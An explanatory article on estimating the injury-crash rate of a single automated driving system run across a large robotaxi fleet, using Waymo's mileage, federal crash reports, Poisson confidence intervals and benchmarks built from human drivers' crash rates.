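# Estimating the failure rate of one AI driving system across a large fleet

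## One driving program in thousands of cars

A company that runs driverless taxis can install the same driving software in every car it owns. The cars' combined record is then close to the record of one driver, and analysts can use it to estimate how often that driver fails, for example in injury crashes per million miles. They borrow most of their methods from older research on human drivers and vehicle safety. Analysts need to apply those methods carefully because thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake.

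Most of the public data come from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo operated in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, meaning miles with no human driver in the car or driving it remotely. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. These five figures add up to the total, so the total seems to leave out the cities that Waymo entered more recently.

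In February 2023, Waymo (2023) presented results from its first million rider-only miles. In an earlier edition of the data page, Waymo reported 220.6 million miles through March 2026. The later total implies that the fleet added 50.7 million miles in the next three months, or more than a million miles every two days.

Recall notices give the best count of the cars. When a US manufacturer finds a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that includes the number of vehicles. For Waymo, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where the cars may drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. The two recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 each, apparently the entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls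 On The Same Day*). Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. The 2026 target looks hard to reach from 4,488 cars in late November.

Other companies publish less. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether that figure includes miles driven under human supervision. Without that detail, nobody can use the figure to estimate how the cars perform unsupervised.

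### What the cars share and where they differ

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving in place of a human. It senses the surroundings, chooses a path, and steers, brakes and accelerates. Automatic emergency braking handles only one small part of driving, and a person is responsible for the rest. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver.

Software is the main thing the cars have in common. A software release is one fixed version of the driving software, installed on many cars. Waymo began installing software that changed how its cars handle freeway construction zones on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). During those two weeks the fleet ran at least two versions of the software, so it was only approximately a single driver.

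The cars also share maps and operating rules, which Waymo can change within a day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. That same day Waymo used new map data and weather-related limits to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from places where such flooding was likely. The restriction made the cars less likely to meet deep water but did not fix the fault, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report.

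The whole fleet also shares remote support. In a confusing situation, a car can contact a human agent, who supplies information about the surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance and cites an independent audit to support its view that the cars remain autonomous. Whether they count as autonomous matters little for estimating a failure rate, because the crash record reflects the agents' advice as well as the software's choices. An estimate based on it applies to the two together.

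Cars in the fleet drive in very different conditions. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, a blog post that relays figures from Bloomberg, reports more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only a few dozen in Denver. These second-hand figures are rough, but they show that a few places supply much of the data in any pooled record. Waymo acknowledges that its crash data include no appreciable snowfall, although Denver gets a lot of snow. Human crash rates also tend to be higher late at night than by day, so two cars with identical software can face different risks if one drives more at night.

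Hardware varies too. Waymo's Jaguar cars run on its fifth-generation system, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In May 2026 the company launched a newer vehicle, the Ojai, which the Los Angeles Times describes as better equipped for extreme weather. A fault can affect one generation or several. The June recall over construction zones covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel, while the flood recall covered the fifth and sixth generations.

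### Faulty cars, failures per mile and failures per year

In two Waymo recalls, the share of cars with a fault shows almost nothing about how often the fault led to a failure. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo estimated that 100% of 3,871 vehicles had the defect, but the chronology it gave NHTSA describes only 13 entries into construction zones. In the flood recall, the estimate was also 100%, of 3,791 vehicles, and the recall described a single event.

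The chance of failure per mile depends on two further things. One is how often the cars meet the trigger, the road situation that turns a fault in the software into a failure. The other is how often a car mishandles the trigger when it comes. The yearly number of failures depends in addition on how far the fleet drives:

failures per year = cars × share with the fault × miles per car per year × failures per mile in a faulty car

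An invented fleet of 4,000 cars drives 50,000 miles per car each year, or 200 million miles in all. (The mileage is realistic, since 50.7 million miles in a quarter, divided among about 3,800 Waymo cars, is a little over 13,000 miles per car.) Every car has the same software fault, triggered by a certain layout of traffic cones that a car meets once in a million miles and mishandles one time in ten. The fleet therefore has one failure per 10 million miles, or 20 a year, while an individual car would average 200 years between failures.

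Suppose instead that the software is sound but 40 cars have a bad sensor, and the fleet again has 20 failures a year. Those 40 cars together drive 2 million miles a year, so they average one failure per 100,000 miles, a hundred times the rate of the cars with the software fault.

| Invented case | Share of cars with the fault | Failures per mile in a faulty car | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
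| Software fault, 4,000 cars | 100% | 1 in 10 million | 20 |
| Bad sensor in 40 of 4,000 cars | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Same software fault, 20,000 cars | 100% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The yearly total alone would not show whether the cause was the bad sensor or the software fault. The owner could deal with the sensor by withdrawing 40 cars, but the software would need a new release or new operating limits. In the last row, growth alone multiplies the yearly total by five, while the driver is exactly as good as before. Something similar has happened on real roads. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but also noted that the company had reported fewer crashes per million miles in each year since 2023.

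### The terms of an estimate

The estimated failure rate can depend on which kind of event an analyst counts as a failure. According to Rivers, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents in October and November 2026. Waymo said no collision or injury followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An analyst who counts injury crashes would record no failures from these incidents, while one who counts entries into closed lanes would record at least eleven.

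Exposure is the amount of driving over which an analyst counts failures, usually measured in miles, and the right measure depends on the type of failure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. An empty car can still hit a cyclist, so empty miles are suitable exposure for that risk, but not for passenger injuries, since there is no passenger to hurt. For entries into closed lanes, the best exposure might be the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, but that number is much harder to obtain than mileage.

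Even with a constant failure rate, the count will vary from month to month by luck. The usual description of that luck is the Poisson model, the assumption that events occur independently at a constant average rate. Multiply the rate by the miles to get the expected number of failures, μ. The probability of exactly *k* failures is then

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

The invented fleet with the software fault drives 20 million miles in about five weeks, and μ, the expected number of failures over that distance, is 2. The model gives a 13.5% probability of no failures in that time and about a 5% probability of five or more. Neither result would be good evidence that the software had changed.

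A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty chance leaves in an estimated rate. If the statistical model is right and analysts could collect the data repeatedly, their method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time. Three failures in 30 million miles give an estimate of 0.10 per million miles, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.29. Thirty failures in 300 million miles give the same estimate with a narrower interval, from 0.07 to 0.14. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals of this kind for its crash rates. Its explanation for general readers somewhat loosely equates statistical significance with 95% confidence that a result is not due to chance. The test supports only the narrower claim that if the fleet and the human drivers had equal rates, a difference that large would occur less than one time in twenty.

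Judging whether a rate is high or low requires comparing it with another rate. A base rate is how often an event happens in a comparison group, called the reference class, before considering the particulars of the case. Waymo gives an adjusted base rate of 1.95 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Phoenix. If an analyst uses San Francisco drivers as the reference class instead, the base rate rises to 6.71, and a fleet with an unchanged record looks more than three times as good.

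An analyst sometimes has evidence about a driving system before it has driven any miles. The analyst can express this evidence as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate chosen before seeing the road data. For a new release, the prior might place most of the probability near the previous release's failure rate and leave some for the possibility that the update made the system much worse. The analyst then updates the distribution as the miles come in. If there have been few failures, the prior can still determine much of the estimate.

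### A long record and a common error

No single person drives enough to give a reliable estimate of their own rate of serious crashes. Waymo (2026) equates 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles per lifetime. At the human rate on Waymo's data page, 0.21 vehicles in serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles, an average driver would be in such a crash about once in five lifetimes. Researchers therefore measure large groups of people, which gives an average over many drivers with different habits. Cars that run the same software share one driver, so their miles can be added together to measure it. How one car behaves at a junction in Phoenix is evidence of how another will behave at a similar junction in Austin.

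Failures in that record are less likely to be independent than failures among a group of human drivers. If one person misreads a certain arrangement of cones, most others will still get past it, but if the Waymo Driver misreads it, every car running that release may do so, and several may meet the cones on the same night. The Poisson model assumes that failures are independent, so its interval will be too narrow in such cases. The 271.3 million miles also cover successive releases, which Waymo pools in most of its analyses because smaller portions of mileage would give weaker statistics. Waymo uses a separate safety process to approve each new release.

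As the fleet grows, the additional miles give a more precise estimate of how often the system fails in the conditions it meets every day. Those miles may provide very little information about a situation the cars have hardly ever met, yet a larger fleet has more cars that could fail when that situation arises.

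## Counting crashes and miles

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal government, while the mileage comes from the company itself. Analysts must decide which reported crashes to count, and their choices can change the fleet's crash rate.

### What operators must report

In 2021 NHTSA ordered a list of companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the third amendment to that order, took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company must consider a crash for reporting if the ADS was driving at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This window includes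 crashes in which the ADS stopped driving shortly before the impact.

The operator must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle needs towing. Less severe crashes go into a monthly report only if they damage property, and the damage must be likely to exceed $1,000 unless the ADS car was the only vehicle in the crash or struck another vehicle or object. Before June 2025, operators had to report every ADS crash, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

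The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's own data, a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report alleged injuries even if it has not verified them. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order's current wording does not require operators to report some crashes with minor injuries. Suppose another car taps the back of a stopped Waymo, causing $500 of damage and leaving the passenger with a sore neck, and nobody goes to hospital. The crash meets none of the conditions for a five-day report. The monthly report does not cover it either, because the damage is small and the Waymo did not strike anything. Waymo says on its data page that operators must report every crash with an alleged injury. In the release notes for that page, Waymo (2025) also expected the June 2025 amendment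 not to affect its injury counts. The text of the order does not quite support either statement. There may be few such crashes, and Waymo may report them anyway, but outsiders cannot tell from the federal files.

The public record depends on this one rule. In December 2024, Donald Trump's transition team reportedly recommended repealing it, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA narrowed the rule instead, and in 2026 it asked to extend the data collection by three years.

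### From reports to counts

NHTSA publishes the reports in downloadable files, which contain more rows than crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, began with 3,773 filings from all ADS operators. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Jang then dropped cases in which the ADS was not verifiably engaged, crashes in parking lots and repeated filings about the same event, which left 2,668 incidents. Checking the written narratives reduced the count to 2,450.

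Companies also describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other operators combined. An analyst who used that filter to study driverless cars in general would get data almost entirely from Waymo.

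Waymo publishes a list of federal report numbers for its own cars and marks which outcomes each crash counts towards. A crash enters the rates only if the Waymo car was in transport and made contact with something during the crash. A car stopped in traffic counts as in transport, but one parked in a valid space does not.

The contact test is narrower than the federal definition. NHTSA also treats a car as involved if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to a collision between others. Waymo leaves those cases out of its rates because the police records for human drivers do not list vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fairer, but if a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count toward the fleet's rate.

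Waymo sorts the remaining crashes into overlapping groups. An any-injury crash is one in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, was allegedly injured. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, including a third vehicle that Waymo's staff identify from video. Counting only airbags in the Waymo itself would lower the airbag crash rate from 0.29 to 0.05 per million miles.

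When the federal report gives a crash's severity as serious or fatal, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash as a serious-injury crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If the police report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a typical filing, from August 2024. It describes a collision between a cyclist and a Waymo, with an alleged minor injury. Under Waymo's rules, this counts as an any-injury crash even though the car was stopped.

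Other cases need more judgement. At first Waymo left out crashes whose injury severity was "Unknown", even when the narrative mentioned an injury. It changed its method in October 2024, in a release that it credits partly to feedback from two outside readers. The new method captured eight crashes that the old one would have missed. In one, a minibike rider fell off near a Waymo, and the bike tumbled into the Waymo's lane and hit the car. The federal report listed no injuries because the rider was hurt in the fall rather than the collision. Waymo now counts the crash because databases of human drivers' crashes would include an injury anywhere in the sequence.

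Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments because so many reported collisions are trivial. It estimates that in 41% of reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo has stopped comparing its total reported collisions with human crashes. The comparison was always difficult, and the $1,000 threshold made it impossible because no human data set has the same reporting rule.

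### Where the miles come from

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require operators to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so the agency does not adjust its crash totals for either. A company with more reported crashes than its rival may simply have driven much further.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage by city and by map cells of about half a square mile. Outsiders can check that the parts add up to the totals, and could compare the California figures with mileage filed with state regulators, but a full audit would need the company's records. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 5%, every crash rate would be about 5% too low. The confidence intervals would not reflect this error, because they account only for chance variation in the number of crashes.

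The miles and the crashes also have to cover the same driving. A rate based on rider-only miles can count only crashes that happened in rider-only operation. Waymo judged its mileage in Atlanta and Mountain View too small for a comparison in June 2025, so it removed both the miles and the crashes in those cities from the pooled figures. Removing only one of the two would have distorted the crash rate.

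### The rates and their intervals

Waymo's published rates through June 2026 are 0.67 any-injury crashes, 0.29 airbag crashes and 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The last figure is too heavily rounded to be much use, since two, three or four crashes in 271.3 million miles would all round to 0.01. Waymo's comparison with human drivers settles the number. The company reports 94.82% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human rate would predict, or 55 fewer. If the fleet had *x* such crashes, the human rate would predict about *x* + 55, and

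*x* / (*x* + 55) = 0.0518

gives *x* = 3. The city figures agree, with one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

The estimated rate is 3 ÷ 271.3, or 0.011 per million miles. An exact Poisson interval starts from the expected number of crashes, μ. Its upper limit is the value of μ at which a fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, so μ = 8.77

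The lower limit is the value at which a fleet would have three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025, so μ = 0.619

Dividing both limits by 271.3 gives an interval from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, so the fleet's serious-injury rate remains quite uncertain even after hundreds of millions of miles. If a late police report turned one unknown case into a serious one, the count would rise from three to four and the estimated rate would rise by a third.

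The same method works for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Crashes implied by Waymo's figures | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 |

The any-injury rate is much more precise because it is based on 183 crashes, and one crash more or fewer would hardly change it. All three intervals may be too narrow because the cars share software.

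Splitting the any-injury crashes by city makes the intervals wider again:

| City | Million miles | Any-injury crashes implied | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.12 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.67 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.87 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.74 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.93 |

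Atlanta's apparently high rate is based on seven crashes, too few to distinguish it from the rate in any of the other cities. The gap between Los Angeles and Phoenix is harder to attribute to chance. It may be due more to the streets and traffic than to the software, which is largely the same in both cities.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Strictly, these are crashed-vehicle rates. Analysts count the vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind and divide by the miles that all vehicles in the group drove. Waymo uses a two-car example to explain how this differs from a crash rate: a collision between two vehicles in the group is one crash but two crashed vehicles.

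Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed in those 200 miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. This second rate matches each driver's record of one crash in 100 miles.

Suppose that a driverless car also drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet. The fleet's record contains one crashed vehicle and 100 miles, because it excludes the other car and its miles. The fleet's rate is 1 per 100 miles, the same as for the two human drivers. An analyst who compared this rate with the figure of 0.5 would conclude that the driverless car crashes twice as often as a human.

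Official summaries often give the number of crashes, which is easy to confuse with the number of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as bad as it should.

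If two Waymo cars in traffic hit each other, both count. One federal report covered two Waymo cars, but one was parked in a valid space, so only the other counted as in transport.

Some safety statistics use injured people per mile instead. Nobody can calculate that from the federal ADS reports, which give only the most severe injury in each crash. The figure would also fall as the fleet grew, even if the cars became no safer, because more crashes would involve two of the fleet's own cars and the same number of injured people would be divided by more fleet miles.

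Companies sometimes prefer to quote miles per crash, the inverse of the crash rate, but differences between these figures are hard to interpret. Waymo borrows an example from a checklist for studies of this kind. One system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

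### What the count leaves out

Waymo counts every qualifying crash regardless of who caused it, and publishes no data on fault because it regards fault as a legal question. The rate of 0.67 is therefore not a rate of driving errors. Of the roughly 183 any-injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and the Waymo was probably the car in front in many of these.

Jang examined crashes of driverless cars from all operators between 2021 and 2024. In rear-end crashes that involved at least a suspected minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. Among human drivers the ratio was one to one. It would still be wrong to drop every crash in which the driverless car was in front, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a collision from behind, and dropping those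 crashes would hide a fault in the software. Jang found no sign of crashes caused this way, although the test was indirect.

The operators write the narratives, so these are not a neutral guide to fault either. Jang had a language model read them and judge which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven of them. Insurance claims are another way to assess fault, because liability depends partly on who was responsible. Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re that found no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles of Waymo's driving.

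Many driving errors are never counted because they do not end in an impact. Besides the entries into closed freeway lanes, they include running a red light at an empty junction and missing a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumps back. Whether an error becomes a crash depends largely on who else is there. Such errors could show that a release is faulty well before the crash rate rises, but NHTSA's order does not require operators to report them.

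Crash counts omit obstruction for the same reason. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A driverless car that delays an ambulance could contribute to a death without crashing, so the crash rate would not change.

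Empty cars also complicate the injury counts. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, somebody was hurt in 44% of those where the car was occupied and 14% of those where it was empty. The two groups may differ in other ways, since cars carrying passengers drive different routes at different times. Even so, if Waymo cut its empty driving, its injury rate per mile could rise with no change in how the cars drive. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of airbag deployment is about as far below the human rate as its injury rate is. That is a good reason to think empty cars do not explain most of the difference in injury rates between Waymo and human drivers.

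### When a human supervises the software

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers and controls speed, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Engineers class this kind of system as Level 2, while an ADS is Level 3 or higher.

A crash caused by the software in a supervised car usually takes two failures. The software makes a dangerous mistake, and the person does not correct it in time:

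crashes per mile = dangerous software mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the person fails to correct

In a hypothetical case, one system makes ten mistakes per million miles that would cause crashes if left uncorrected, and its alert drivers fail to correct 2% of them. A better system makes one such mistake per million miles, but its drivers have come to trust it and fail to correct 20%. Both systems have 0.2 crashes per million miles. Without the drivers, the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

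When a driver can take over, the crash rate measures the software and the driver together. To estimate how the software would perform alone, an analyst needs a record of when drivers took over and has to work out, usually by simulation, which takeovers prevented a crash.

The federal data on supervised systems are also less complete. Companies must report a Level 2 crash only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a struck vulnerable road user. NHTSA warns that manufacturers may never learn of some crashes, because the cars are mostly privately owned and many cannot send detailed data back. Companies whose cars do send such data will tend to report more crashes. By December 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones in the federal data, according to Reuters, as cited by Engadget. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith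 pointed out that Tesla had more such cars on the road than other companies and collected more real-time crash data. Without the miles driven with each system, those totals cannot show whether FSD is safer than its rivals.

Tesla's robotaxis should be easier to assess if nobody supervises them, but the company's public figure of 10 million autonomous miles does not show how many of those miles were driverless. In crash reports, NHTSA found that companies had sometimes filed Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes and the reverse, which is a particular problem for a company that runs both kinds of system. Operators can also ask the agency to keep a crash narrative confidential, though outsiders may need it to tell what happened.

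Even if all 10 million miles were driverless, they would support only a rough estimate. A fleet with Waymo's any-injury rate would have about seven such crashes over that distance. That count gives an interval from 0.28 to 1.44 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be less than half of Waymo's or more than twice as high.

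## Choosing the human drivers to compare with

An analyst can compare Waymo's rate of 0.67 any-injury crashes per million miles with many different human crash rates. A Waymo car in Los Angeles is one of the county's cars, a taxi, a fairly new vehicle and, for part of the day, a car driving in the dark. Each description puts it in a different reference class, with a different base rate. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. More data cannot settle it, because the right group depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

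The choice of city alone makes a large difference to the comparison. Waymo's adjusted rate for human drivers is 1.95 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own cars in Los Angeles have a rate of 0.86, which is 65% below the human rate there, 56% below the human rate in Phoenix and 87% below the one in San Francisco.

A comparison that pools the cities still depends on which human drivers it includes. The human injury crash rate that Waymo uses for all its cities together is 3.77, the average of the city rates weighted by the miles its cars drive in each. San Francisco accounts for 30% of those miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the human rates predict. Leaving San Francisco out reduces Waymo's advantage over human drivers from 82% to 73%, although Waymo's own crash rate hardly changes.

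A common rule is to use the narrowest group that still has reliable statistics. The US average is usually too broad. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists differences in driving environment, vehicle age and the definition of crash severity as reasons national rates are often not comparable. A group such as taxi drivers in new cars on wet nights in one district of Los Angeles is too narrow, because nobody has mileage data for it.

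### Building a benchmark

Waymo's benchmarks start from a 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues, who took state records of police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage for the areas where Waymo operates. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, and kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's cars used, which excluded freeways.

Each restriction has to apply to both the crashes and the miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements happened on freeways. An analyst who removed the freeway miles but not those crashes would overstate the human rate on ordinary streets by 28%.

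The police never hear about many crashes. Some drivers stay quiet to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while a company that did the same would be breaking a federal order. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means that the police record 68 of every 100. It scales up the human injury rate to match:

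corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

The correction makes the human rate 47% higher. In Phoenix, it raises the police-reported rate from about 1.33 to the published 1.95. Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.56 is 71% below the corrected figure and 58% below the uncorrected one. In Los Angeles, removing the correction would reduce the difference from 65% to 49%.

Leaving out the correction biases the comparison against Waymo, whose count includes alleged injuries that may never have reached the police. But the 32% is uncertain. It comes from police and insurance data and a national telephone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily calculate a confidence interval for the figure and that the true share may vary from place to place. Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo does not correct the human rate for them, and its own rate is still 82% lower.

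The last step accounts for where in a city the cars drive. A method by Chen and colleagues divides the city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the fleet's share of miles there:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of fleet miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

In an invented city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so their citywide average is 2. A robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, so weighting the human rates by where the fleet drives gives a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. If the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, its rate equals the citywide average but is 56% below the weighted benchmark. If the fleet did less than 20% of its driving downtown, the weighting would lower the benchmark and make the fleet look worse.

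The choice of area seems to matter a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area without weighting it by location, and found a human rate of 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco would be 4.56, more than three times as high. In Phoenix the two methods agree at 1.33, and in Los Angeles they give 1.73 and 1.69. The San Francisco rates probably differ because Waymo's cars there drive mainly in the dense city, where people crash far more often per mile than in the surrounding suburbs.

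Location weighting cannot correct for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low for a fair comparison. Alternatively, the software may perform worse relative to human drivers in the dark than in daylight. Separating these explanations would require mileage by hour for both Waymo and human drivers.

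### Average drivers, careful drivers and taxi drivers

Even on the same streets, an analyst can compare the fleet with several groups of people.

| Human group | What an analyst can ask | Is the mileage known? |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the area | Do crashes fall when the fleet replaces average human driving? | Yes, from public road statistics |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the system drive as well as a careful person? | No |
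| Drivers of new cars | How much of the difference might come from newer vehicles? | Not in the usual public data, though insurers can estimate claim rates |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Is a driverless taxi safer than one with a driver? | Partly, from company data |

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, because it wants to measure the cars' effect on current road safety. Teoh and colleagues made the same choice, but warned that crashing less often than humans does not make a driverless fleet "safe". They distinguish how people drive from how well a person could drive.

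A crash rate for careful drivers is hard to estimate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. Police reports may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but they don't supply that mileage. The same person can also be attentive on one street and distracted on the next. In simulated collisions, which require no mileage data, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict.

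An analyst could still set a rough lower limit on careful drivers' crash rate by removing every crashed vehicle with an impaired or inattentive driver from the human count and leaving all the miles in. The resulting rate would be too low, because careless drivers drove some of those miles. Waymo's injury rate is 82% below the human average, so careful drivers could match it only if careless drivers accounted for at least 82% of the crashed vehicles. That seems unlikely, because the other driver in a crash is often careful, but police records of inattention are too poor to rule it out.

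Ride-hailing drivers are in some ways the closest match, since they pick up passengers at the kerb and drive where customers want to go. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for them across a wide range of outcomes, but some narrower data exist. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised automated cars and with the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. They cite a human ride-hailing benchmark that Cruise published in 2023, as well as annual data that ride-hailing companies report to California's utilities regulator. The Cruise benchmark has a drawback, since the company would have used it to judge its own cars.

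### Four comparisons

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crash rates across 56.7 million rider-only miles with the human benchmarks described above, for each of eleven crash types. Waymo did the research itself and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. By Jang's account, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier Waymo study covering 7.1 million miles had found an 80% lower rate of any-injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes.

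Waymo has since applied this method to its 271.3 million miles. For crashes with any injury, its largest categories include these:

| Crash type | Crashes predicted from human rates | Waymo crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

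Intersection crashes account for almost half of the total difference of 841 crashes. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the table, which fits the evidence that the driverless car is usually the one in front.

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by reducing the driverless count and leaving the human count as the police recorded it. IIHS, which is funded by car insurers, published the study. It is more independent of Waymo than the company's own staff, although Waymo's data page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

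The three researchers read federal reports on 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or did not involve the automation, along with two that had no usable narrative. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

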